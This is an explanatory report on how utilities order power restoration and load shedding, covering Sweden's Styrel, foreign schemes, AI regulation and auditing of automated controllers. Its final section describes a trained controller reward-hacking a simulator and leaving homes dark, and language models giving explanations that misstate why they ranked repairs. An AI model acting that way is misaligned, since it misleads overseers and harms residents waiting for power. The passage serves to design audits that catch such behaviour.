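The dilemma also assumed, unrealistically, that nobody on line A depended on medical equipment. Nationally, about one person in 135 does, so 3,000 homes averaging 2.5 people each would include about 55 such people, though not all of them would be at risk of dying. Starting with the largest line will therefore often help the most patients as well. The choice between helping more people and helping those in greatest need is hardest where patients live on small lines, and a utility can identify those lines only if its register is reasonably complete.

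Another difference is that a patient who doesn't get a donated liver may never get one, whereas almost everyone in an outage eventually gets power back. Persad and colleagues say that treating the sickest first makes sense when scarcity is temporary, because doctors may be able to help the others later. The case for starting with people in danger is therefore stronger in restoration than in organ transplantation. But Persad and colleagues also warn that a temporary shortage doesn't guarantee a second chance to save someone whose condition is getting worse. A patient with a draining battery is in a similar position.

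The biggest difference is that people can sometimes get what they need without a repair. In the dilemma, someone could bring the three patients charged batteries or drive them to a hospital within eight hours, so the crew could start with line A. In *A Service-based Approach to the Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, Clark, Seager and Chester (2021) suggest substitutes for whole communities, such as trucking in drinking water or using buses to keep people warm or cool. In October 2023, the US Department of Energy announced it would invest in dozens of resilience hubs and microgrids to supply key community buildings when the grid is down, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Power outages leave poor communities in the dark longer*.

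A substitute for grid power is a good reason to delay someone's repair only if it reaches them. If a utility lowers a home's priority because there is a battery in a warehouse, and the van delivering it gets stuck behind a fallen tree, the patient has neither the battery nor the early repair. It would be safer to keep the home's priority until somebody confirms the battery is running or the patient has arrived somewhere with power. Moving can also be expensive, as it was for the Nashville family who paid for a hotel to run their daughter's equipment. A utility that expects patients to make their own arrangements shifts part of the cost of its repair order onto them.

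### Ranking services by what people need

Substitutes for electricity make sense because people want electricity for what it lets them do. Clark and colleagues base a ranking on this idea. They criticise the US government's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which has grown since the 1980s from public works to include chemicals, manufacturing and national monuments. The government has never set out the values that justify the list or said which sectors should come first in a crisis.

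One alternative to surveying people's willingness to pay draws on the capabilities approach of the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges policies by what people are actually able to do and be. People differ in how well they can turn resources into such abilities. Someone on a ventilator, for example, needs more electricity than a healthy neighbour to have the same chance of staying alive. This need is a better reason for priority than willingness to pay, because it doesn't depend on income.

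Clark and colleagues decide which abilities matter most in a crisis by combining Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Water, food and emergency services come first. Security, transport, health care and finance follow, then services that support relationships and education, and finally recreation. Clark and colleagues would then trace what each service depends on. Planners would give priority to electricity for pumping drinking water, refrigerating food and performing urgent medical procedures, rather than protecting the whole energy sector.

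This is more useful than a list of sectors, but the ranking is open to dispute. Sen declined to produce a fixed list of basic capabilities, arguing that people should choose them openly and often through public debate. Other critics say that what matters most depends on the situation. Clark and colleagues cite a study of 123 countries that found only a weak tendency for people to meet their needs in a particular order. Even a strong tendency would only show what motivates people, not what a utility owes them.

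The placement of some services is also questionable. Communications are in the third level because they support relationships, but people also need a working phone to call an ambulance. Tracing the dependencies should correct this, though planners could then argue over almost every service. The ranking doesn't help a dispatcher choose between two districts that both need water, either. And priorities may need to change during a disaster, but Hoff (2023) notes that the federal system has two fixed tiers and no process for changing priorities.

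### Affirmative power restoration

Tormos-Aponte and colleagues propose "affirmative power restoration" as a way to choose between districts. Utilities would still restore essential services first, but they would also use social vulnerability indices to identify marginalised communities to prioritise. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2024) also lists prioritising disinvested neighbourhoods, in both maintenance and restoration, as a key course of action.

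There are two separate arguments for restoring service first to people with less money, poorer health or no way to leave. One is that the same outage does them more harm. The other is redress, since some of these communities have had less investment and longer outages in the past.

If the aim is to prevent harm, a district's score is a crude guide to the households in it. A composite index can also include factors that had little to do with past delays, so a utility should check its own records before choosing an index.

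Restoring a neighbourhood first as a form of redress doesn't fix its weak poles or overhanging trees. Ji and Ganz, who worked on the study of eight southeastern hurricanes, recommend that utilities also replace ageing poles and trim trees with disadvantaged communities in mind. This would help before the next storm without making anyone else wait for a repair. But the work could take years, and until it is done, a faster repair may be the only help a utility can give.

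The case for prioritizing vulnerable districts also depends on how much priority they get, which Tormos-Aponte and colleagues don't specify. Using vulnerability to choose between repairs of similar size would delay few people, but always repairing vulnerable districts first could leave thousands of homes waiting for a long repair that serves a handful. Mao and colleagues found that directing scarce power towards more vulnerable places can sometimes improve fairness at little extra cost, so a utility should look for those cases first.

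### What the public prefers

*Public Perception of Power Restoration Priorities*, a student research poster by Murray-Tuite, gives some evidence about which of these reasons people accept. It analyses a US survey by researchers at Virginia Tech and Clemson University, in which about 1,700 people ranked six possible rules for restoring power and transport after a disaster. Restoring essential services first was the top choice of 43%, while 48% put "those who pay the most" last. Each figure would have been about 17% if people had ranked the rules at random, so both preferences are clear, though neither reached a majority.

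After adjusting for other characteristics, respondents with a whole-house battery had about 58% lower odds of ranking essential services first and about 59% lower odds of ranking the highest payers last. White respondents had higher odds of making both choices. But 19% of respondents said they had a whole-house battery, which seems very high for the United States. The sample may be unusual, or some people may have misunderstood the question.

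In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan studied small groups that discussed a hypothetical choice between four patients. The public seemed to favour a combination of meeting need, maximising benefit and treating people equally. This fits the conclusion of Persad and colleagues that no single principle is enough, but it doesn't show how people would combine these principles when a repair crew has to choose between two streets.

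More specific questions could be more useful to a utility. On a worksheet from Groundswell (2025), which covers outages from one day to more than two weeks, people score services such as food, fuel, medicines and shelter from 0 to 5. They also say where they would go first for each service and why. A utility could learn from the answers that a whole district depends on one pharmacy that isn't on any list of critical facilities.

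Popularity is a good reason for choosing between rules that are all acceptable. If two restoration orders protect patients equally well and differ only in whether schools or shops come next, residents' preferences should count for a lot. But popularity can't justify leaving a small group in danger, because residents who depend on medical devices would lose almost any vote in which everyone else put their own convenience first. Broad support for "essential services" also doesn't determine which services are essential, which was the dispute over Texas gas sites, Florida nursing homes and data centres.

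## Where are priority orders set in public, and how well does that work?

Utilities usually decide which customers to restore or spare first, but in a few countries public authorities rank users in advance under published rules. The most elaborate example is Styrel, Sweden's national process for deciding which electricity users to protect in a shortage. *Is There Enough Power?* (Große and Olausson, 2023) compared Styrel with planning in several other countries and found none that fully matched it.

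Styrel applies only to load shedding. If Sweden runs short of power, the national grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, can order grid companies to cut off customers within 15 minutes. According to the Swedish Energy Agency's manual for the process, *Styrel Handbok 2023-2025* (Energimyndigheten, 2023), Svenska kraftnät has never given such an order, though the country has come close several times. There is therefore no evidence about how well the priority lists would protect anyone, although there is good evidence about how officials draw them up.

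### From equal risk to least harm

Swedish law used to require companies to shed load "as fairly as possible". Ramboll's *Stöd i tolkning av Styrels prioritetsklasser* (2023), a guide to the priority classes for local officials, explains that this meant giving everyone the same risk of losing power, whatever the consequences. Grid companies had no legal right to spare a hospital. Since 2012, the law has required them to prioritize the users that matter most to society, as far as the grid allows. According to both the guide and the handbook, the aim is to limit harm, not to achieve absolute fairness.

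Officials put each user they want to protect in one of seven classes, and everyone else falls into an eighth. Große (2021), in *Multi-Level Planning for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Resilience against Power Shortages*, lists the classes with the points that each one carries:

| Class | Electricity users | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large effect on life and health within hours | 7 |
| 2 | Large effect on vital functions of society within hours | 6 |
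| 3 | Large effect on life and health within days | 5 |
| 4 | Large effect on vital functions of society within days | 4 |
| 5 | Large economic value | 3 |
| 6 | Major importance for the environment | 2 |
| 7 | Importance for social and cultural values | 1 |
| 8 | All other users | 0 |

Facilities needed to run the electricity system come ahead of all eight classes. Most homes and businesses are in class 8, which officials leave off the lists.

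The order of the classes is a value choice. In 2010, the energy agency proposed putting vital functions of society ahead of life and health, and the environment ahead of economic value. Sweden adopted a version that reverses both rankings. It also puts a service that society needs within hours ahead of a danger to life that takes days to develop. That makes sense for a short power cut, and the agency expects disconnections to last only a few hours. In a longer shortage, companies can rotate the cuts between areas, if possible without cutting off the highest-priority users.

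### How a class becomes a place in the queue

Grid companies usually have to switch off whole lines rather than single users, so a user's priority class doesn't directly set its place in the disconnection order. Officials have to turn the list of users into a list of lines. About 100 national agencies, 21 county boards, 290 municipalities and 160 grid companies have taken part in this work.

National agencies first list and classify the sites they are responsible for, and county boards pass these lists to the municipalities. The municipalities add local sites, such as care homes and waterworks. Grid companies then identify the line that supplies each site, and the municipalities rank the lines. Each county board merges its municipalities' rankings into one, which the grid companies use to plan disconnections.

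The municipalities' spreadsheet treats the numbered classes as weights, although they look like strict tiers. It adds up the points of all the listed sites on each line and ranks the lines by their totals. A line supplying three large factories, worth 3 points each, would total 9 points and rank above a line supplying an emergency hospital, worth 7. A line supplying eight museums would also rank above the hospital's line.

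Municipal staff can correct such results by hand, and the agency encourages them to check the order. Große and Olausson still consider the calculation inadequate. A simple alternative would be to rank lines by their most important site and use the totals only to break ties. The hospital would then come first however many museums were on the other line, but a line with one class 1 site would also outrank a line with fifty class 2 sites.

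Adding up points also rewards listing many sites. Große and Olausson found that officials tended to put all sites of one type, such as every preschool, in the same class without considering which mattered most in a shortage. Agencies and municipalities also tended to overrate sites in their own area of responsibility. The handbook advises restraint, because if too many lines have priority, the most critical users may lose power anyway. But under its rules, a municipality can more easily raise the class an agency has given a site than lower it, because only lowering it requires consulting those concerned.

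Switching power by line also protects unlisted users who share a line with a listed one, as it does for a hospital's neighbours elsewhere. Ramboll calls these users free riders but sees an advantage, because some petrol stations and cash machines will probably keep their power without anyone having to rank them.

### Officials with little time and old lists

Große and Olausson base their criticisms mainly on interviews from a 2015–2018 research project, so the criticisms concern the first two rounds of planning, in 2010–11 and 2014–15. In most municipalities and county boards, one person made the decisions, often alongside other work. More than half of the county officials from the first round had been replaced by the second, and 40% of the municipal officials in the second round had not taken part in the first. Some new officials copied the old priorities without reviewing them because their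 predecessors had often left poor records.

Municipalities also lacked the time to find and contact private operators, so they concentrated almost entirely on the services they ran themselves. Private companies run much of what a community depends on, including telephone networks and food distribution, so the lists probably left out many important sites. Under the 2023 handbook, officials should send private operators a form to fill in, but they still need time to find the operators and assess the answers.

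Even a careful list goes out of date as companies rebuild their grids and rename lines. Große and Olausson estimate that such changes affect about 3% of a company's lines a year. If the lines that change each year are random, about 11% of the links between sites and lines will be out of date after the planned four years between rounds, and about 22% after eight. The second round ended in 2015, and Energimyndigheten's *Beslut om ytterligare förskjutning av styrels planeringsomgång 2019-2021* (2020) moved the end of the third to 2023, eight years later. After Russia invaded Ukraine, municipalities could choose how much of the third and fourth rounds to carry out.

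The fourth round ran from the national agencies' deadline in September 2023 to the grid companies' deadline in December 2025. By the handbook's estimate, the work from the municipalities onward takes nine months in total, but a clinic that opened in 2024 could easily have missed its municipality's deadline and been left out of the plans. The timetable in *Styrel* (Eriksson, 2025), a presentation by an official at the energy agency, includes a revision every year. Annual revisions should help more than making each round more thorough, if somebody has time to do them.

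### Who can see the list, and who answers for it?

In the first round, county boards could see which sites were on each line. In the second, they received only summary information, partly for security and partly to avoid arguments about how municipalities had used the classes. A county board could then see that two municipalities had each ranked a line first, but not that one line supplied a regional hospital and the other a small care home. To merge the rankings, it had to assume that all the municipalities had judged their sites in the same way.

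According to guidance on the website of Kristianstads kommun, a municipality in southern Sweden, results can differ between municipalities because each makes local judgements, and county boards should coordinate them. The boards can hardly do that without knowing what they are comparing. Ramboll reports that some officials wanted a binding national list instead, but the guide rejects the idea because the importance of a site depends on local conditions. That is a good reason, since a petrol station matters more if it is the only one in a valley than if it is one of twenty in a city. Even so, somebody needs to be able to check the local judgements.

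Municipalities are responsible for managing local crises, but they don't learn whether the lines they ranked highest kept that priority, so they can't tell which care homes most need a generator. Only nine of the roughly 160 grid companies have the task of cutting load in the critical first phase. The three largest of these nine also each deliver power to 40 to 60 smaller companies, but can't see which lines in those companies' grids have priority. If they have to cut power to a smaller grid at short notice, they may cut off the users that the municipalities there tried to protect.

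If a hospital lost power, it would be hard to say who was responsible. Große and Olausson name four candidates: the municipality that classified the hospital, the county board that merged the lists, the grid company that switched off the line and the energy agency that designed the process. The lists are only advice to Svenska kraftnät, and nobody can appeal its order to disconnect, so a business that a municipality leaves off its list has little to appeal against.

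The Swedish government and the energy agency are revising parts of the process. A 2025 ordinance requires the agency to follow up how well the method works, and county boards to give it data on request (Regeringen, 2025). Under Energimyndigheten's draft rules, *Statens energimyndighets föreskrifter om planering för prioritering av samhällsviktiga elanvändare*, municipalities would rank only users, and county boards would rank the lines. The boards could then compare sites across a whole county, but municipal staff would lose their chance to correct a bad ranking of lines. Officials would also have to ignore backup generators, so a clinic that could run for days on its own would get as much protection as one with no backup. In June 2026, the agency's list of rules still contained the 2013 version (Energimyndigheten, 2026).

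### Britain, Australia and American telephone lines

Three other systems avoid some of these problems by ranking fewer things or by ranking them differently.

Britain's government publishes the Electricity Supply Emergency Code, which mainly handles a shortage by cutting customers off in turn. It divides them into 18 lettered blocks and switches each off for three hours at a time. Each block loses power about three times a week if one block is off at a time, or six times if two are. The code exempts certain sites, such as major hospitals, but generally only if they have their own supply line. This keeps neighbours from sharing the exemption, but it also excludes important sites on shared lines. People who use medical equipment at home are cut off in turn like everyone else. Households can look up their block, so they can find out when to charge a battery. Britain last used rota cuts in the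 1970s, so the present code is untested.

In eastern and southern Australia, the National Electricity Rules let the states set the priority order. Each state's coordinator gives the market operator, AEMO, a schedule of sensitive loads in order of priority. The coordinator can also name loads that AEMO may not cut without permission. One official is therefore responsible for each schedule, which is clearer than Sweden's chain of authorities, but the public can't see its contents.

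Australia has had to shed load several times. During a heatwave in South Australia in February 2017, AEMO ordered a cut of 100 megawatts, but a software fault caused the distribution company to cut about 300. Some 90,000 customers lost power. Even a schedule that puts the right customers last can't protect those in the middle if the company cuts three times as much as it needs to.

The US Telecommunications Service Priority programme covers repairs rather than shortages. A federal office gives individual telephone and data circuits a restoration level from 1 to 5, and after a disaster, telecommunications companies have to repair them in that order before ordinary circuits. Hospitals, emergency call centres and utilities can apply, but organisations outside the federal government need a federal sponsor. They usually pay a fee and have to confirm from time to time that they still need the priority.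 Both requirements help keep the list short and up to date, which Sweden has found difficult. The fee may also deter a small clinic that needs the priority as much as a bank does.

| System | Who decides | What the public can see | How to challenge a decision | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styrel | Agencies, municipalities and county boards rank; Svenska kraftnät orders the cuts | The method and classes | No appeal against an order to disconnect | Never |
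| British code | Government sets the criteria; network companies apply them | The code, and each household's block | Sites can apply for protection; households take their turn | No rota cuts since the 1970s |
| Australian sensitive loads | A coordinator for each state | The rules, but not the schedules | No appeal for customers in the national rules | Several times, including 2017 |
| US telecommunications priority | A federal office | The rules, but not the list of circuits | Appeal to the office, then to the federal communications regulator | After the 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, among others |

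The American programme has the clearest right of appeal and the easiest task. A circuit belongs to a known user, so the office can give that user a priority level and the user can dispute it. In an electricity shortage, a decision about one line affects everyone on it, and sparing that line means cutting another. Whoever heard one customer's appeal would therefore have to consider people who weren't part of the case.

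### Belgium's cities and countryside

Publishing a priority order can draw objections from people whose areas rank low, as it did in Belgium in 2014. Three of the country's seven nuclear reactors were out of service as winter approached, and the authorities published a plan showing which municipalities they would disconnect together. The plan spared the centres of larger cities and put most of the cuts in rural areas, where people objected that they would lose power so that city residents could keep theirs.

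A blackout in a city centre can trap people in lifts, stop trains and affect several hospitals at once. These are reasons to protect lifts, trains and hospitals, but the plan also protected every shop and flat nearby. Rotating the cuts between rural areas would have shared the burden among villages while still sparing the cities. If the authorities could not switch off parts of a city separately, they could still have compensated the areas that would lose power in its place.

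Belgium got through the winter without using the plan. Publishing it caused anger, but it also let people argue about the plan in the autumn, when there was still time to change it or prepare for it. Swedes would have a hard time doing the same. In the autumn of 2022, when a shortage looked more likely than it had for years, businesses and members of the public asked Styrel officials who had priority and why. The officials could explain the classes, but the ranking of lines isn't public.

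### What can be published safely?

Governments have a good reason to keep some of this information secret, because a list of the lines that supply hospitals, waterworks and military sites would help an attacker. The Swedish Energy Agency deliberately left sensitive information out of its public plan for electricity crises, and the draft rules for Styrel refer to Sweden's secrecy and security laws.

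Officials can publish the classes and the method of adding up points while keeping details about specific sites secret. The classes and method contain most of the value choices, and an attacker learns little from them. If the Swedish agency published a worked example with invented sites, anyone could see that three factories outrank a hospital. Telling each site's operator the site's status would reveal little more, because the operator already knows where the site is and what it does. Officials could also give a municipality the final rank of its own lines through a secure channel.

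People can check whether an area gets special treatment by looking at totals, without needing addresses. A county could publish the share of households in each municipality that are on protected lines. If the share were 60% in one municipality and 5% in the next, residents could ask why without knowing which line supplied the hospital. The county might have to group very small municipalities together, since a figure for a village with two lines could reveal which one is protected.

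Secrecy does the most damage when it keeps information from the people who have to use it. A county board that is not told the names of sites cannot leak them, but it may rank the sites wrongly. Große and Olausson note that information security includes keeping information accurate and available to authorised users, as well as confidential.

### Why repair orders are less public

None of the three electricity systems sets the order in which crews repair storm damage, so a Swedish municipality that has ranked its care homes can't assume that crews will use the ranking after a storm.

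One reason is that the lines still work in a shortage, so officials can rank them years ahead. Nobody can rank repairs before knowing what will break, how long each repair will take and which roads will be blocked. The American telecommunications programme avoids this problem by ranking services instead of faults. Companies know the priority level of an emergency call centre's circuit before a hurricane, and they work out which repairs it needs afterwards.

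Public authorities could do the same for electricity by setting the priority classes and leaving dispatchers to apply them to the damage. Sweden already has such classes, but its final lists contain only line names and rank numbers. After a storm, a grid company using these lists would know that a line was important but not whether it served a ventilator ward, which might need power within hours, or a food warehouse, which could wait a day.

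Some American states set part of the repair order in law, as Ohio does for hospitals and Massachusetts for life-support customers. These rules establish who should come first, but not how many other customers may wait, or for how long, while a crew makes the priority repair.

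## How can an AI controller's priorities be stated, checked and overruled?

Governments have started to regulate the AI that utilities use, mostly for safety and security. The rules rarely cover the restoration order followed by a controller, which is software that chooses or carries out switching, dispatch or load shedding. A utility that wants people to be able to challenge its priorities would have to do more than the law requires.

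### New York's inventory

New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit on 17 September 2026 of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

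Each utility must also disclose its policies for managing AI, and Utility Dive reports that the commission will compare them with accepted governance frameworks. Asking for a list is a sensible start, because the commission acknowledged that it didn't know how much AI the state's utilities were using.

The risks the commission named include algorithmic bias, which could cover software that regularly puts the same districts last. But the reported requirements don't include a system's objective, its weights or the waiting times it produces. A utility could file a complete inventory without revealing that its software counts a nursing home as one customer.

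The inventory could also miss some important rules. Fixed switching software seems to fit the order's broad definition of AI, because it makes decisions for objectives that people set, but it is neither machine learning nor generative AI. A spreadsheet that staff sort by hand, like Nashville's, probably isn't AI, so a utility might not have to report it even if it determines who waits 12 days for power, while it might have to report a billing chatbot.

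### What Europe's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as keeping logs and letting people oversee and stop them. Software used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating is high-risk, but few restoration tools would qualify under the European Commission's draft guidelines. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, explains that a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. The category excludes software that only improves performance, efficiency or cost. It also excludes software at a company that hasn't been designated a critical entity, so the same product could be high-risk at one utility but not at another.

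The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of software that is and isn't high-risk. Software that warns a control room of a likely outage isn't high-risk, because operators decide what to do and the grid can run safely without the warnings. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk. By the same reasoning, a tool that only proposes a repair order probably isn't high-risk, but a controller that sheds load to prevent a collapse probably is.

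Such a controller would qualify because it protects the grid, even though it also determines whose power goes off. Similarly, the Commission classes one kind of traffic-control software as high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions or block ambulances. That software can also give some road users priority over others, but the fairness of those priorities doesn't affect its classification. The Act's general duties could still affect the order in which power is cut, since providers of high-risk systems have to consider foreseeable risks to people's health. For a load-shedding controller, those should include the risk to patients at home.

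Two other provisions would apply more directly to the ordering rule, but both exclude critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them and the arrangements for complaints. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the second provision, which entitles people to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The exclusion makes sense for a water-pressure sensor, which doesn't rank anyone, but much less for a controller that chooses which districts to disconnect.

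Emergency services don't have this exemption. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that software that sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances is high-risk, and McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* adds software for emergency patient triage. A public ambulance service would therefore have to assess which groups its dispatch software could harm, while the electricity company would have no such duty for software that ranks repairs to power lines that serve the same patients.

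None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use before the start date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties.

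### Fairness and security guidance

In its 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI in Britain's energy sector, Ofgem asks companies for outcomes that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. Fairness could apply to the order in which service is restored, but the word alone does little to determine that order, because it could mean either horizontal or vertical fairness.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, weigh them against the benefits, test and govern the systems, and make sure people can intervene. This advice is useful for preventing dangerous failures, but an operator could follow all of it and still have a controller that restores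 service to the same district last in every storm.

### A sample priority statement

A utility could go further by publishing a priority statement, a short document that states what its controller minimises, what prices it uses and who may change its decisions. The table shows one for the invented example of a single crew with four faults to repair: in a business district (A), a suburb (B), a rural branch (C) and the branch supplying a water pump (D). The crew would still deal with live wires and other immediate hazards first.

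| Part | Sample wording | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Minimise money lost, plus a price for each hour that a device-dependent resident has no power | Divide each repair's combined hourly harm by its length, and start with the highest score |
| Price | $1,000 per resident-hour | A scores 7,750, B 5,000, C about 4,167 and D 1,000, so the order is A-B-C-D |
| Limit | No water pump may run out of backup power | The pump has fuel for ten hours and needs a delivery or a repair by then |
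| Left out | Discomfort at home, and residents who haven't registered | The suburb's 2,000 customers count for $5 an hour each, plus its ten registered residents |
| Overrides | The duty manager may change the order for a recorded medical or safety reason | Moving C ahead of B adds $56,000 of loss and saves 36 resident-hours |

Any price between $167 and $1,556 gives the same order, so an official who thinks $300 is right and another who prefers $1,500 could both approve this statement.

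The order depends on a fuel truck getting to the pump. If the road is blocked, the crew has to repair the pump by hour ten, and the best order becomes D-A-B-C. That adds $283,000 of loss and 162 resident-hours. A planner who saw those figures before the storm would have a strong reason to arrange a second fuel supplier.

The price also matters more when the road is blocked. Raising it from the approved $1,000 to $1,100 would change the best order to B-D-A-C. Even at $1,000, choosing B-D-A-C would add only about $8,000 to a combined total of $1.75 million. The controller should flag near-ties like this, because a dispatcher with information the controller lacks can then change the order without adding much to the total.

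### Who should approve the prices?

Engineers can calculate the effects of each value assigned to an hour without power, but they have no special authority to choose that value. A body that answers to the people waiting for power should approve it. This could be the state regulator for a private utility or the city council for a municipal one. The same body should approve any default that comes with a vendor's software.

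It should do this before the storm season, when nobody knows whose street will lose power. That makes it harder for officials to adjust a price to help someone they know. It doesn't make them impartial, because they would still know which districts have long rural lines or expensive shops.

The approving body also has to be able to reject the statement. If it receives only one proposed price, it will probably approve whatever the utility wants. The utility should therefore show what would have happened in past storms under several rules.

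### Replaying a storm

This table compares four rules on the same four faults, on the assumption that the fuel truck gets to the pump.

| Rule | Order | Loss | Average customer's wait | Average device-dependent resident's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample statement | A-B-C-D | $710,000 | 12.1 hours | 16.0 hours |
| Most customers per repair hour | B-A-C-D | $870,000 | 6.8 hours | 14.0 hours |
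| Money only | A-B-D-C | $691,000 | 12.5 hours | 19.1 hours |
| Device-dependent residents only | C-B-A-D | $1,278,000 | 11.1 hours | 8.2 hours |

The sample statement gives device-dependent residents an explicit weight, yet they wait longer than they would under the usual customer rule, which ignores them. This is because ten of them live in the suburb, which the statement ranks below the business district. Someone who read only the statement would probably expect them to wait less.

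In the replay, the customer rule adds $160,000 of loss compared with the sample statement but saves 72 resident-hours and 14,400 customer-hours. At $1,000 each, the resident-hours are worth $72,000, which leaves $88,000 of added loss, or about $6.11 for each customer-hour saved. The customer rule is therefore better if an hour without power costs each customer more than about $6.11 on top of the losses already counted. A council that believes it does could add a price for ordinary customers' time before approving the statement.

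A fair replay uses only what the dispatcher knew at the time. Suppose the estimate for the rural repair was six hours, but the crew finished it in four. A replay that used the actual time would score the branch at 6,250 and put it ahead of the suburb, making it look as if the dispatcher had broken the rule. A separate replay with actual times is still useful for finding out how much harm the bad estimates caused.

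Auditors should replay several storms and vary the repair times, because a rule that does well after one storm may do badly after another. They should also report the waits of the slowest tenth of customers in each group, since averages can hide a few people who waited for days. They would have to combine very small groups with others, because neighbours might recognise individuals from a published figure. The business district, for example, has only two device-dependent residents.

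### Logs and overrides

To check a controller, auditors need a full dispatch log and a record of the software version, the weights, the data the controller had at each decision, the order it proposed and the order crews followed. If the controller uses a fixed formula, an auditor should be able to rerun it on the same data and get the same proposed order. If the result differs, either the log is incomplete or the utility used a different rule from the one it published.

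Anyone on the crew should be able to stop unsafe work immediately, but only a few named staff should be able to move a job up the queue, because that affects people who aren't there to object. They should have to record a reason, and the software could first show them what the change would cost. If a manager moves the rural branch ahead of the suburb, each resident-hour saved costs about $1,556, which is more than the approved $1,000. The manager may still be right, perhaps because a battery on the branch has failed, and should record that as the reason.

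Executives, board members and elected officials often have useful information. They should be able to report that someone is in danger, but not choose which job comes next. In Nashville, this rule would have let the chief executive report a board member's failing generator through the same process as any other caller.

A utility also needs to decide what the controller does when nobody answers a request for approval. If it waits, a hospital could stay without power because a manager is asleep. If it goes ahead, the approval is only a formality. One option is to let it carry out any order that satisfies the published limits and wait for approval only on changes that would break them. Load-shedding relays act too quickly for anyone to approve each operation, so people have to approve in advance which blocks of customers they can disconnect.

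After each major event, the utility should publish how long each group waited, how many overrides there were and why they were made. It should also explain any case in which the controller or a manager broke a published limit. If managers often make the same override, the rule is probably missing something. The approving body could then change the statement of priorities, which is better than leaving the manager on duty each night to correct it.

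### Which objections hold up?

Setting the controller's priorities and limits beforehand saves time during a storm because staff don't have to debate them then. Utilities that worry about delay have more reason to object to requiring several signatures for each override. The stated priorities also won't cover some situations, such as a fire at a shelter that opened that morning, so staff need the authority to act first and record the reason within a few hours.

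As with Sweden's priority classes, publishing priorities could help an attacker mainly if the utility names the sites and lines. Someone who knows the formula could also send false reports to draw crews away from a place they want to keep dark. A utility can reduce this risk by checking reports against meters and other sensors. It should also delay publishing detailed replays and let an independent auditor see any data too sensitive to release. With these precautions, the risk of attack justifies keeping site lists secret, but not the rule.

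The objection that customers will game the categories is stronger. In the example, 12 false registrations in the suburb would move it ahead of the business district. The increase from 10 registrations to 22 could look like better enrolment, because at the national rate about 37 people in 2,000 homes would depend on powered medical equipment. Medical confirmation and random checks would help, but every extra form keeps out some people who qualify. Keeping the rule secret isn't a good solution, because well-connected customers can often find out how it works. This objection therefore holds in part, and a utility has to accept some false claims to avoid missing real ones.

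Explicit prices will probably provoke outrage too. A headline could unfairly claim that a utility values a child's oxygen at $1,000 an hour. Oregon's ranking of medical treatments suggests that officials may abandon a formula once people see its results. Limits can remove the most troubling trade-offs. A utility could promise, for example, that nobody on a ventilator will be left without both grid power and a working backup, whatever the cost to shops. It would still need a price, or something that acts like one, for less serious harm. The risk of outrage is a weak reason to hide that price, because the controller would still act on it.

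Overrides can also bring back the favouritism that a fixed rule was meant to prevent. Banning them would be dangerous, because a controller can't respond to a hospital generator fire that nobody has entered in the system. A better safeguard is to show the approving manager the medical or safety reason for a request but not the requester's name. Auditors could then compare how often the utility accepted requests made for similar reasons by officials and by ordinary callers. With only 20 overrides in a storm, that comparison would detect only very large differences, so someone would also have to read each case. These steps would make favouritism harder to hide, but a manager who recognises an address could still help a friend.

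Staff may instead approve whatever the controller proposes. A record that someone accepted 1,000 recommendations doesn't prove that they checked any of them. In training exercises, a utility could insert obvious errors, such as a hospital listed as an empty warehouse, and count how many the operators catch. If they miss most of the errors, their approval gives patients little protection.

### When a controller doesn't follow its statement

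If a controller uses a fixed formula, an auditor can read the code to check whether it follows its stated priorities. That isn't possible for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and its simulator may have rewarded behaviour that its developers didn't intend. If the simulator counts a home as restored once the street line is live, for example, the policy would earn no reward for sending a crew to repair a broken wire between the street and the house. The utility could truthfully publish its objective as "restore homes" while the policy left some of them dark.

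The reasons a language model gives for its ranking may not be the ones that determined it, even if they seem more informative than a table of weights. In the repair test with GPT-3.5, for example, an explanation that mentioned only the damage and the residents' vulnerability couldn't account for the changes caused by rewording the prompt. Putting a price in the prompt may not be enough either, since some of the models Yamin and colleagues tested adjusted too little.

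Behavioural tests avoid relying on the explanation. An auditor can give the controller a choice between two repairs, change one number at a time, and see when its decision flips. Take the suburb and the rural branch, and let *n* be the number of device-dependent residents on the branch. If the controller's price for a resident-hour is *λ*, it should be indifferent when

(1,000 + *nλ*) / 6 = (10,000 + 10*λ*) / 4, which gives *λ* = 14,000 / (*n* − 15).

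At the published price of $1,000 per resident-hour, the controller should switch from the suburb to the branch when the branch has 29 residents. If it doesn't switch until the branch has 45, it is acting as if a resident-hour were worth about $467. The utility's published price would then be more than twice the one implied by the controller's choices, even if the controller's explanations were convincing.

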